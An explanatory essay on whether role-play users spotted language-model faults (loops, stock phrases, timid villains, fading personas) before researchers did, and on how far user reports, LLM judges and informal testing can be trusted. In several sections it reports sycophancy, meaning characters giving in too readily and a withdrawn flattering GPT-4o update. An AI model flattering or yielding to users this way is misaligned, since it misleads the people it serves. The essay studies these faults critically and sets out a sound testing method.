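Hobbyists built DRY and XTC before anyone published a controlled test of either, so they had noticed repetition by then. Researchers may have noticed it earlier. Where users did notice something first, researchers may have found it later on their own.

A user's report can anticipate, corroborate or influence research. It anticipates research if it has an earlier date and is specific enough for an experiment to contradict, as "Radka apologises after three refusals" is and "Radka is boring" is not. It corroborates research if it came later or has no date, but the user made the observation independently. It influences research only if there is a documented link, such as a citation, a shared author, a shared dataset or a developer's statement, so a report can anticipate a study without influencing it.

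The oldest reports come from players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player can type anything and a language model continues the story. Nick Walton, then a student, released the first version in spring 2019 and a much more capable one that December. By February 2020, the game had more than a million players. Like today's role-play users, these players wrote one character's part while a model wrote the others.

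The table gives the earliest dates found on each side, and older records could move either column back.

| Complaint | Earliest user report | Earliest research | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loops | AI Dungeon in 2019, described in retrospect | A ban on repeated sequences, 2017; studies of looping, 2019 | Research came first. Users corroborated it and later influenced work on remedies |
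| Stock phrases and names | A recurring AI Dungeon character, by 2021; "shivers down her spine", August 2024 | Paech and colleagues, October 2025 | Users anticipated and influenced it |
| Villains too kind | *Positivity Bias?*, February or March 2024 | Overly positive stories, July 2024; villains, November 2025 | Users anticipated it |
| Personality fades | AI Dungeon players, undated | Models losing hold of their system prompts, 2024 | Users corroborated part of it |
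| Characters give in | *Positivity Bias?*, February or March 2024 | Sycophancy in general, 2022; simulated clients who are too cooperative, 2025 | Research came first on sycophancy, users on characters |

### Loops and Count Grey

The first version of AI Dungeon could get into "loops of endless repetition", according to *2019*, a retrospective article about the game. Researchers already knew about the problem. Weidmann and colleagues cite several studies of looping from 2019, and a 2017 paper for the outright ban on repeated sequences, one of the methods they compared with DRY. The players probably hadn't read any of this and didn't need to, since repeated sentences are easy to notice. Their experience supports the research but didn't come before it.

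Players noticed recurring names years before researchers did. According to TV Tropes, a wiki whose volunteers catalogue storytelling conventions, a character called Count Grey kept turning up in unrelated adventures and derailing the plot with godlike powers. Other regulars included Kyros, Ragnor, a vampire named Victoria and several mad scientists. Players on the anonymous forum 4chan joked about the Count's secret agenda, and Latitude, the company behind the game, acknowledged the phenomenon. In 2021 somebody read the choose-your-own-adventure stories that Walton had used to fine-tune the model and found most of these characters in them, often as murderers and sadists.

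Anyone could have tested the claim about Count Grey by starting twenty new games and counting how many he appeared in. The claim came about four years before the *Antislop* paper. The search for his origin resembles Hamilton and Mimno's 2026 search for Elias and his lighthouse in the data behind OLMo 3. The player's search was easier, because a model fine-tuned on a small collection of stories can pick up characters directly from them.

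Count Grey is therefore an early example of how a model can bring the same name into unrelated stories, but not of the stranger finding that models from different companies often use the same names, such as Elara. The evidence is also second-hand, since it comes from a wiki that anyone can edit and the account doesn't name the person who made the discovery.

The earliest firm date for users noticing overused phrases is August 2024, when p-e-w used "shivers down her spine" to explain why he had invented XTC. The *Antislop* paper came out 14 months later. By that paper's measure, the phrase was a poor example of a real problem.

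Users named particular phrases that recur across unrelated chats before researchers did, but researchers had worried about variety in general for much longer. Paech et al. and Weidmann et al. both measure variety partly by counting distinct word sequences, a method they credit to a 2016 paper.

### Villains, fading characters and characters who give in

The case that users noticed first is strongest for villains. Sergal222 complained about timid, apologetic villains in early 2024. About twenty months later, Yi and colleagues wrote that models' ability to portray antagonistic characters "remains largely unexamined". Researchers often say this about their own topic, but the closest earlier result here, a July 2024 finding that machine-written stories are uniformly positive, also came after Sergal222's post. The hobbyist SicariusSicariiStuff was already advertising *Negative_LLAMA_70B* as a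 model with less positivity bias ten months before the villain study.

AI Dungeon players describe almost the opposite problem. According to undated observations on TV Tropes' *AI Dungeon 2* page, enemies often kill the player at the first chance, and surrendering usually gets the player shot. The game first ran on GPT-2, a text predictor that hadn't been trained to be a polite assistant. The contrast is only weak evidence that post-training softens villains, because Walton had also fine-tuned the model on violent stories. The page is also inconsistent, since it notes that fights tend to favour the player and that vicious dictators from history can turn out kind and caring.

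The same page describes early problems similar to persona drift. A character might return in a later scene sharing only a name with the earlier version. A player who chose to be nonhuman would gradually start to move and act like a human. According to the page, the only real fix was to keep repeating what the character was. SillyTavern users now do much the same with reminders at the end of their prompts.

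These players mostly blamed the model's short memory, since it could use only recent text and whatever they had told the game to remember. GPT-2 also had no default assistant persona for a character to fade into. Users who complain today that Radka offers travel advice while her card is still in the prompt are making a different claim. The AI Dungeon reports support the general observation that characters change, but not the claim that they turn into assistants.

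Whether users were the first to notice that characters give in depends on which fault is meant. Research on sycophancy goes back to 2022, well before the RPMerge discussion. But villains who apologise after a few refusals show in-character agreement, and Sergal222's post predates the 2025 and 2026 studies of simulated counselling clients who cooperate too readily.

### How hobbyists' work reached researchers

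Even if users reported a problem before a paper did, that doesn't show that any researcher read their report. Anyone who asks a chatbot to play Joffrey may notice that he is too mild. The prompts in the Moral RolePlay test resemble what SillyTavern sends to a model, but a researcher who wanted a model to play a character could easily arrive at the same arrangement independently.

The evidence of a link is better for repetition. Weidmann and colleagues credit Weidmann's 2024 code proposal for both DRY and the loop rate, the main measure in their evaluation. They also cite two programmers, by their GitHub usernames l3utterfly and awtrisk, for DRY's inclusion in llama.cpp and ExLlamaV2. This work clearly influenced research into stopping loops, though not the discovery that models loop.

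The *Antislop* paper has links to hobbyists. Its lead author, Samuel Paech, gives his affiliation as "Independent". To find overused phrases and to test writing quality, Paech and colleagues used Reddit prompts from a collection that a hobbyist called Nitral-AI had published in 2024.

Their research began with tools that hobbyists had made and tried to improve on them. They explain why neither of the hobbyists' samplers, XTC and DRY, solves their problem. XTC removes the most likely tokens, which aren't necessarily the ones a model overuses. DRY compares the text only with the current chat, so it can't detect a phrase that appears once in each of a hundred chats. They also acknowledge that ExLlama, a program for running models at home, already had a phrase-banning feature that worked much like theirs.

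These links are not fully independent, since the DRY and *Antislop* papers share three authors, two of whom also worked on the min-p paper. A few people who take hobbyists' inventions seriously can account for most of the documented influence, so the papers don't show that researchers in general follow role-play forums.

Researchers could also learn from users through shared data. PIPPA, a dataset published in 2023, consists of Character.AI conversations that users donated, but someone could train a model on it without knowing any of those users' complaints. The study of moral and immoral characters by Jun and colleagues comes closer to learning from users. It took some of its character categories from popular RisuAI cards, so users' taste in characters influenced what the researchers tested. The researchers may still have noticed the trouble with villains by themselves.

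### Did developers respond?

Latitude makes its money from people who play these stories, so it has good reason to listen to them. According to AI Dungeon's help pages, the company trained a model called Muse to produce fewer AI clichés, which users had already complained about on the forums. It worked with Gryphe Padar, a hobbyist who also makes role-play models independently, to make the 12-billion-parameter version from a Mistral model. The developer claims that Muse uses fewer clichés, but testing this would take a count like the one in the *Antislop* paper.

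The help pages also say that players can try changing the instructions to get the company's Wayfarer Small 2 model to write their own character's actions, but warn them to expect a slower, more repetitive story because the model wasn't trained to do this. Developers seldom give users such a specific prediction, and any player could check it by running the same story with and without the changed instructions.

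It is harder to tell whether feedback had any effect on general-purpose models. In a second post titled *Feedback* on Google's developer forum, a user compares three versions of Gemini for long collaborative stories. The user had already posted complaints about Gemini 3.0 on the forum. Their worst problem with that version was that it put a happy resolution into the first response. The user found that 3.1 had stopped doing this, that morally grey characters were more realistic, and that characters no longer gave in immediately.

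A complaint came before the improvement, but nobody in the thread says why Google changed the model. Its developers may have seen the same fault in their own tests, or changed something else that happened to affect endings. The improvement is also only one person's impression, and that person reports a major difference in quality from one day to the next. When someone in the thread asks for a model as good as Gemini 2.5, another user names GLM 5.1 and MiMo but says both are "plagued by positivity bias", MiMo less so.

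In the same post, the user complains of new faults in 3.1, including one that sounds like the caricature problem. A character described as big gets "massive hands" and a "towering presence" even in quiet scenes. After about 50,000 tokens, the model keeps restating that a guarded character is guarded, although dozens of scenes have already shown it. The user eventually went back to Gemini 2.5. In one reply, someone asks Google to treat qualities such as depth and literary warmth as "explicit evaluation dimensions", which would make the company test for qualities that users now judge informally.

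OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update provides better evidence, because within days of the first complaints the company explained what it had changed and why. However, those complaints came from ChatGPT users in general, not role-play users in particular.

### Why older reports are hard to find

A chronology like the one above favours researchers, because papers carry dates and stay online, while forum posts often do neither. 4chan deletes old threads automatically, and the original jokes about Count Grey survive only where somebody copied them. Much discussion of SillyTavern takes place on Discord, where search engines can't reach it. Users also delete their posts and accounts. On Hugging Face, a saved copy of the list of RPMerge discussions gives the age of Sergal222's complaint as "10 months ago", and readers can't work out the date unless they know when the copy was made.

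Users' words for these problems have changed too. In the other discussion titled *Positivity Bias?*, KayJayEno worries about "positivism" and is pleased to find very little "GPTism". The only example that turned up was "He knew then that there was no turning back." A search for "slop" would miss that post and the Gemini user's complaint about old "isms" such as "brooked no argument". AI Dungeon players had no general term for their problem, so a researcher would need to know the name Count Grey to search for their complaints.

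Users can also describe a different fault in similar words. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes a Character.AI user who found the service's filter boring for dark role-play because "not every story is sparkles and fun". The user was complaining about a filter that blocks content, so although the quote sounds like an early complaint about positivity bias, it isn't evidence of how kindly the model would have played the villain.

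Even a post with a reliable date may be about the wrong model. By the summer of 2020, AI Dungeon offered GPT-3, and many people used the game to try the model because they had no other access to it. On 2 August, the game's founder, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, to stop people from using the game to bypass OpenAI's access limits. The company had also fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own data and cut replies short at certain points. A player who wrote a villain into the opening prompt that summer and reported that GPT-3 had made him too gentle may have been describing GPT-2.

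## How far can the users' reports be trusted?

A forum post might read, "GLM makes Radka apologise to everyone. DeepSeek doesn't do it nearly as much. It's the safety training." The post contains three claims that deserve different amounts of trust: that a behaviour occurs, that one model shows it more than another, and that a particular cause explains it.

A single saved chat can show that Radka apologised, as long as it includes her character card and everything that led up to the apology. A user who wants to show that GLM does this more often than DeepSeek has to count apologies from both models under the same conditions. Showing that safety training is responsible requires changing the training and leaving everything else alone, which hardly any user can do. Even Jun and colleagues, who compared one model before and after preference training, couldn't separate the effect of safety from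 that of general agreeableness.

We have little reason to doubt that Sergal222's villains on RPMerge apologised, but we don't know whether the model or the character card caused the apologies.

### How many replies does a comparison need?

Suppose a user generates ten replies from each model at the same point in a chat, and Radka apologises in six of GLM's replies and three of DeepSeek's. GLM appears to have the flaw twice as often.

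Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. Nine of the 20 replies contain an apology. If the models behaved alike, those nine would be spread at random over the two sets of ten, and the chance that k of them were GLM's would be

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The probability of exactly six is 0.15. Adding the more lopsided splits, and the equivalent ones in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.37. When nine of 20 replies contain an apology, two identical models would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

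The models may still differ in how apologetic they are; ten replies from each are too few to tell. With the same proportions, p falls to 0.11 at 20 replies each and 0.04 at 30. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, a user needs about 50 replies from each model for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

Even 50 swipes, or regenerated replies, all come from one scene, so swipes from the tavern can show how two models handle that scene but not how they play mercenaries in general. p-e-w also noticed that in a long chat, a model tends to give every swipe roughly the same structure.

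*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), a role-play benchmark, used more varied material. One model plays the character, a second plays the user and two others score the replies. Each tested model held 64 conversations, covering 8 characters and 8 situations. The three best models in English scored 4.65, 4.63 and 4.63 out of 5, with margins of error between 0.05 and 0.07, so the scores were too close to rank them. A user who has tried three models with one favourite character card has much less evidence for ranking them.

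### Same model, different results

Two users can both count carefully and still disagree, because they may not have tested quite the same thing.

The same sampler settings can affect two models differently. When RedDragonGecko complained that XTC, a sampler that removes likely words, made a Mistral model "much dumber", p-e-w replied that Mistral models give several tokens similar probabilities. More tokens then pass XTC's threshold, so it discards a larger number of sensible choices. Gemma 2 kept repeating phrases at the settings Gusev used for most models, so he raised its temperature and added a frequency penalty. A user who ran Gemma 2 at the common settings could fairly report that it was repetitive, even though the fault might not appear at Gusev's adjusted settings.

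Compression is harder to notice. To fit a large model on home graphics cards, people store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. RedDragonGecko's copy used about 5 bits per parameter, whereas developers often release models with 16. A user with the full version might see fewer mistakes both with and without XTC, though this doesn't invalidate a comparison between the two settings. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, uses a test that requires long outputs to check companies that host its open models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, this catches compression damage "that short benchmarks hide". Role-play chats are very long, so users may well run into such damage, and they are likely to blame the model for it.

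Users can also mistake a wrong chat template for a bad model. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and without the right markers a model may ramble or write the user's lines. Even the template that comes with a model can be faulty. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates. The problem there was with how the model called outside tools, but a role-play user who downloaded an early copy would have had the old template too.

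The wording of the card matters as well, and may explain why Marinara's villains were cruel on the same model that made Sergal222's timid.

Users' own choices can distort a report even when the setup is sound. A saved chat contains only the replies that the user kept. If a user swipes away every reply in which Radka is kind, the transcript will show the model playing her perfectly. Another user might post a screenshot of her most absurd apology without saying how many replies it took to get it. Readers can't tell from either record how often the model breaks character.

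A user who knows a model's name may also judge its replies by its reputation. p-e-w knew which of his three sample stories XTC had produced when he called that one "Clearly the best overall". It may well have been the best, but a reader who didn't know would be a better judge. It is unclear how much role-play users are influenced by knowing the name, but hiding it is easy.

Finally, users learn from one another what to look for. Someone who has just read a list of stock phrases will notice the next "voice barely above a whisper", which they might have missed a week earlier. Fifty complaints about a phrase from people who read the same thread are therefore not fifty independent observations. This may be how "shivers down her spine" became a well-known example of slop despite being a poor one.

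### What the users do well

Gusev writes that direct interaction is the most effective way to judge a model's conversation, but that people often lack the time. Role-play users have that time. In *PingPong*, the judges scored 288 replies from 64 conversations, an average of 4.5 per conversation. The longest dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* had 102 rounds, which is unusual in research. A user whose story runs past 50,000 tokens can find faults that don't appear in a short test.

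Users also cover more characters. *PingPong* and *Persistent Personas?* each used eight, while a forum's users play hundreds, many of them invented and therefore absent from any model's training data. Because users can regenerate a reply repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, they can learn whether a bad one was typical or a fluke.

If a report is about a downloadable model, another user can check it by loading the same file, character card, history and settings and repeating the count. The individual replies will differ, but the rates should be similar. If they aren't, one user has made a mistake or has a different setup, and they can compare files to find out which.

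### Complaints about hosted services

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt by Character.AI's users after the company replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. The company's official feedback thread had 1,000 comments, almost all negative. In the most popular comment, a user called PipSqueak 2 "way over dramatic". One user told the reporter that the model felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate action but often took no part in dialogue.

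The reporter had never seen a user base "so uniformly upset". Users may have agreed because the fault was obvious, but they had also read each other's complaints. They were also angry that, in the same period, the company had added advertisements, new filters and age checks, and had tightened the limits on free use. Users annoyed by these changes may have judged the new model harshly.

The complaint about dialogue is specific enough to test, for example by measuring how much of each reply is speech. A user could do this for PipSqueak 2. For the old models, only saved chats remain, which contain the replies that people chose to keep.

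Sometimes a company can confirm that users were right. In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) later traced the reports to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, about 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made the code that selects tokens sometimes drop the most likely one, as XTC does on purpose.

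Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The users' reports didn't point to any single cause, and Anthropic calls them "confusing and contradictory". Its description of the first fault explains why. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so one user could get ten bad replies in a row while another got ten good ones. Both would have had good reason to trust what they saw, but neither would have learned how often the fault occurred. The rate also depended on the host. On Amazon's service, the same fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

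In this case the users were right that the answers had become worse, but they were less accurate about the cause. Anthropic says that faults alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but the account is detailed and unflattering enough to be believable.

Open-weight models have the same problem when somebody else runs them. Willison notes that even knowing how much a host has compressed a model may not be enough to predict its performance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that compares a host's outputs with those of the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting an alteration. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial API endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 gave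 outputs that didn't match Meta's released weights. Those outputs weren't necessarily worse, but people using those endpoints were not testing quite the model they named.

*Token Arena* (2026) proposes a continuous check with a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. Its score for a host is

F = 100 × (1 − D / Z)

where D measures how far the host's token probabilities differ from those of the developer's own service, and Z is a scaling constant. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, and one below 95 as compressed or modified. With a figure like this, a role-play user could rule out the host before blaming a model for a bland Radka.

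### What research on informal testing has found

People outside role-play communities also judge models by trying them, which many call vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues studied this practice in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs, Reddit and YouTube. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answers.

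To see whether personalising matters, they rewrote programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models choose the better answer from each user's point of view. As a control, they also reworded the problems without personalising them. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company.

| Imaginary user | Original problems | Personalised problems | Neutral rewording |
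|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

For the beginner, the preferred model changed completely when the request included the beginner's situation, probably because GPT-5.1 tends to give brief solutions unless asked for more, while GPT-OSS-20B explains like a tutor by default. So two people can disagree about which model is better and both be right about their own use.

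The experiments covered only single programming questions. People agreed with the judging models in 89% of cases on the original problems, but the researchers could not confirm that they would also agree on the personalised ones. Still, a character card and a long history are far more personal than a programming question, so "DeepSeek is better" could easily be true for someone who writes terse mercenaries and false for someone who writes long romances.

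### Are other judges more reliable?

If forum reports are unreliable, the obvious alternatives are votes from many people and scores from LLM judges. Both have trouble with role-play.

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, asked models which of two replies to the same role-play dialogue was better. They compared the models' answers with the majority choice of three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language technology. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 69.1% of the time, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Some reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences, did no better than guessing. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on rankings of role-play replies reached 88.3%, so the annotators' taste was consistent enough to learn.

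A judge should at least be able to tell characters apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models read a short exchange from a novel, script or video and pick the speaker of a line from four or five candidates. The best model was right 68.8% of the time and people 90.8%. The researchers had removed the easy cases, so the figures exaggerate how often a model would confuse two ordinary characters, such as Radka and the courier, who are not much alike.

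In *PingPong*, the judging models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for how entertaining a reply was, but only 0.46 for whether it stayed in character, which is what most of the complaints here are about.

Other studies report better results. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing agents with memory, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. For spoken role-play, *SpeechRole* (2025) found that, on most measures, people and a judging model ranked more than three-quarters of pairs of systems in the same order. Newer judges may be better. The tasks also differ, and ranking systems of clearly different quality is easier than choosing between two decent replies.

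*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested language models on pairs of writing that differed in quality but not in grammar, accuracy or length. The models agreed with people's preferences only 53.9% of the time on average. One of them, OpenAI's o3, agreed 72.0% of the time on poetry and 21.7% on scripts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reused some of these pairs and reports that 11 professional evaluators trained for eight hours before scoring them. Role-play was one of the eight kinds of writing.

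Votes from ordinary readers are a doubtful substitute for experts' opinions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found in one test that 82.7% of experts preferred human writing to a model's, compared with 44.0% of lay readers, who tended to reward text that "flows well". The two groups came closer after the researchers fine-tuned the model on good books, with 62.2% of experts and 68.9% of lay readers preferring the model's writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that readers fall into groups with different tastes, and that these groups correspond closely to expertise. Neither study was about role-play, where votes have another drawback because people tend to reward replies that agree with them.

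Experienced role-play users probably fall between the two groups. They have read enough machine-written fiction to be tired of its recurring patterns, as experts are, but they read for pleasure and judge a story partly by whether it went the way they wanted.

### Whose preferences do the reports represent?

The reports come mostly from people who want immersive fiction, and some of that fiction is romantic or sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the role-play text on OpenRouter was tagged as games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. The adult share may be an underestimate, because the classifier saw only the beginning of each prompt and a story can become sexual later. The figures have no separate category for romance without sex.

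These users may see a safeguard as a defect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in *PingPong*'s English ranking although it refused something in 28% of its conversations. A user whose stories often triggered refusals would call the same model unusable. Character.AI's users listed its filters and age checks among the changes that had ruined the app. But families of users who killed themselves after using the app are suing the company, and Pennsylvania is suing it because characters had claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

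Suppose a user stops writing as the courier and says that he himself wants to die, and the model stops playing Radka to offer help. A report that "the model broke character" would be accurate, but this shouldn't count as a fault. Ding and colleagues include safety among the abilities of a good role-play model, though many users would not. A report is therefore most useful when it describes what the model did separately from whether the user liked it.

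A consensus on an English-language forum also may not hold for people who write in other languages. Llama 3.1 70B was among the top three in *PingPong*'s English ranking but missed the top ten in Russian.

### Turning a report into evidence

A user who suspects that one model's characters give in more easily than another's could test it as follows.

1. Define the behaviour before generating anything, in words that a stranger could apply. "Radka agrees to escort the courier without payment or security" is clear enough, and "Radka feels flat" isn't. DRY was easier to test than min-p partly because people can count loops.
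2. Save the whole prompt as the model receives it, along with the template and sampler settings. For a downloaded model, record the exact file and its compression. For a hosted one, record the provider, date and time.
3. Write ten scenes with ten different cards in which the character ought to refuse. Add a few in which the character ought to agree, such as a generous healer, or a model that refuses everyone will look perfect.
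4. Decide in advance how many replies to generate, for example five per scene from each model, and keep them all.
5. Remove the models' names, shuffle the replies and have two people mark them separately. Report how often the two agree.
6. Publish the counts for each scene with the prompts and every reply, so that someone else can repeat the test.

The ten scenes in which the character ought to refuse give 50 replies from each model. Comparing the models scene by scene is safer because replies from the same scene resemble each other. If one model gives in more often in nine of the ten scenes, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

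To test a suspected cause, the user would repeat the process with only that one thing changed. Someone who blames the character card can rewrite a line of it, and someone who blames the host can send the same prompts to another host. Someone who blames safety training usually can't run this test, because few developers release two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training.
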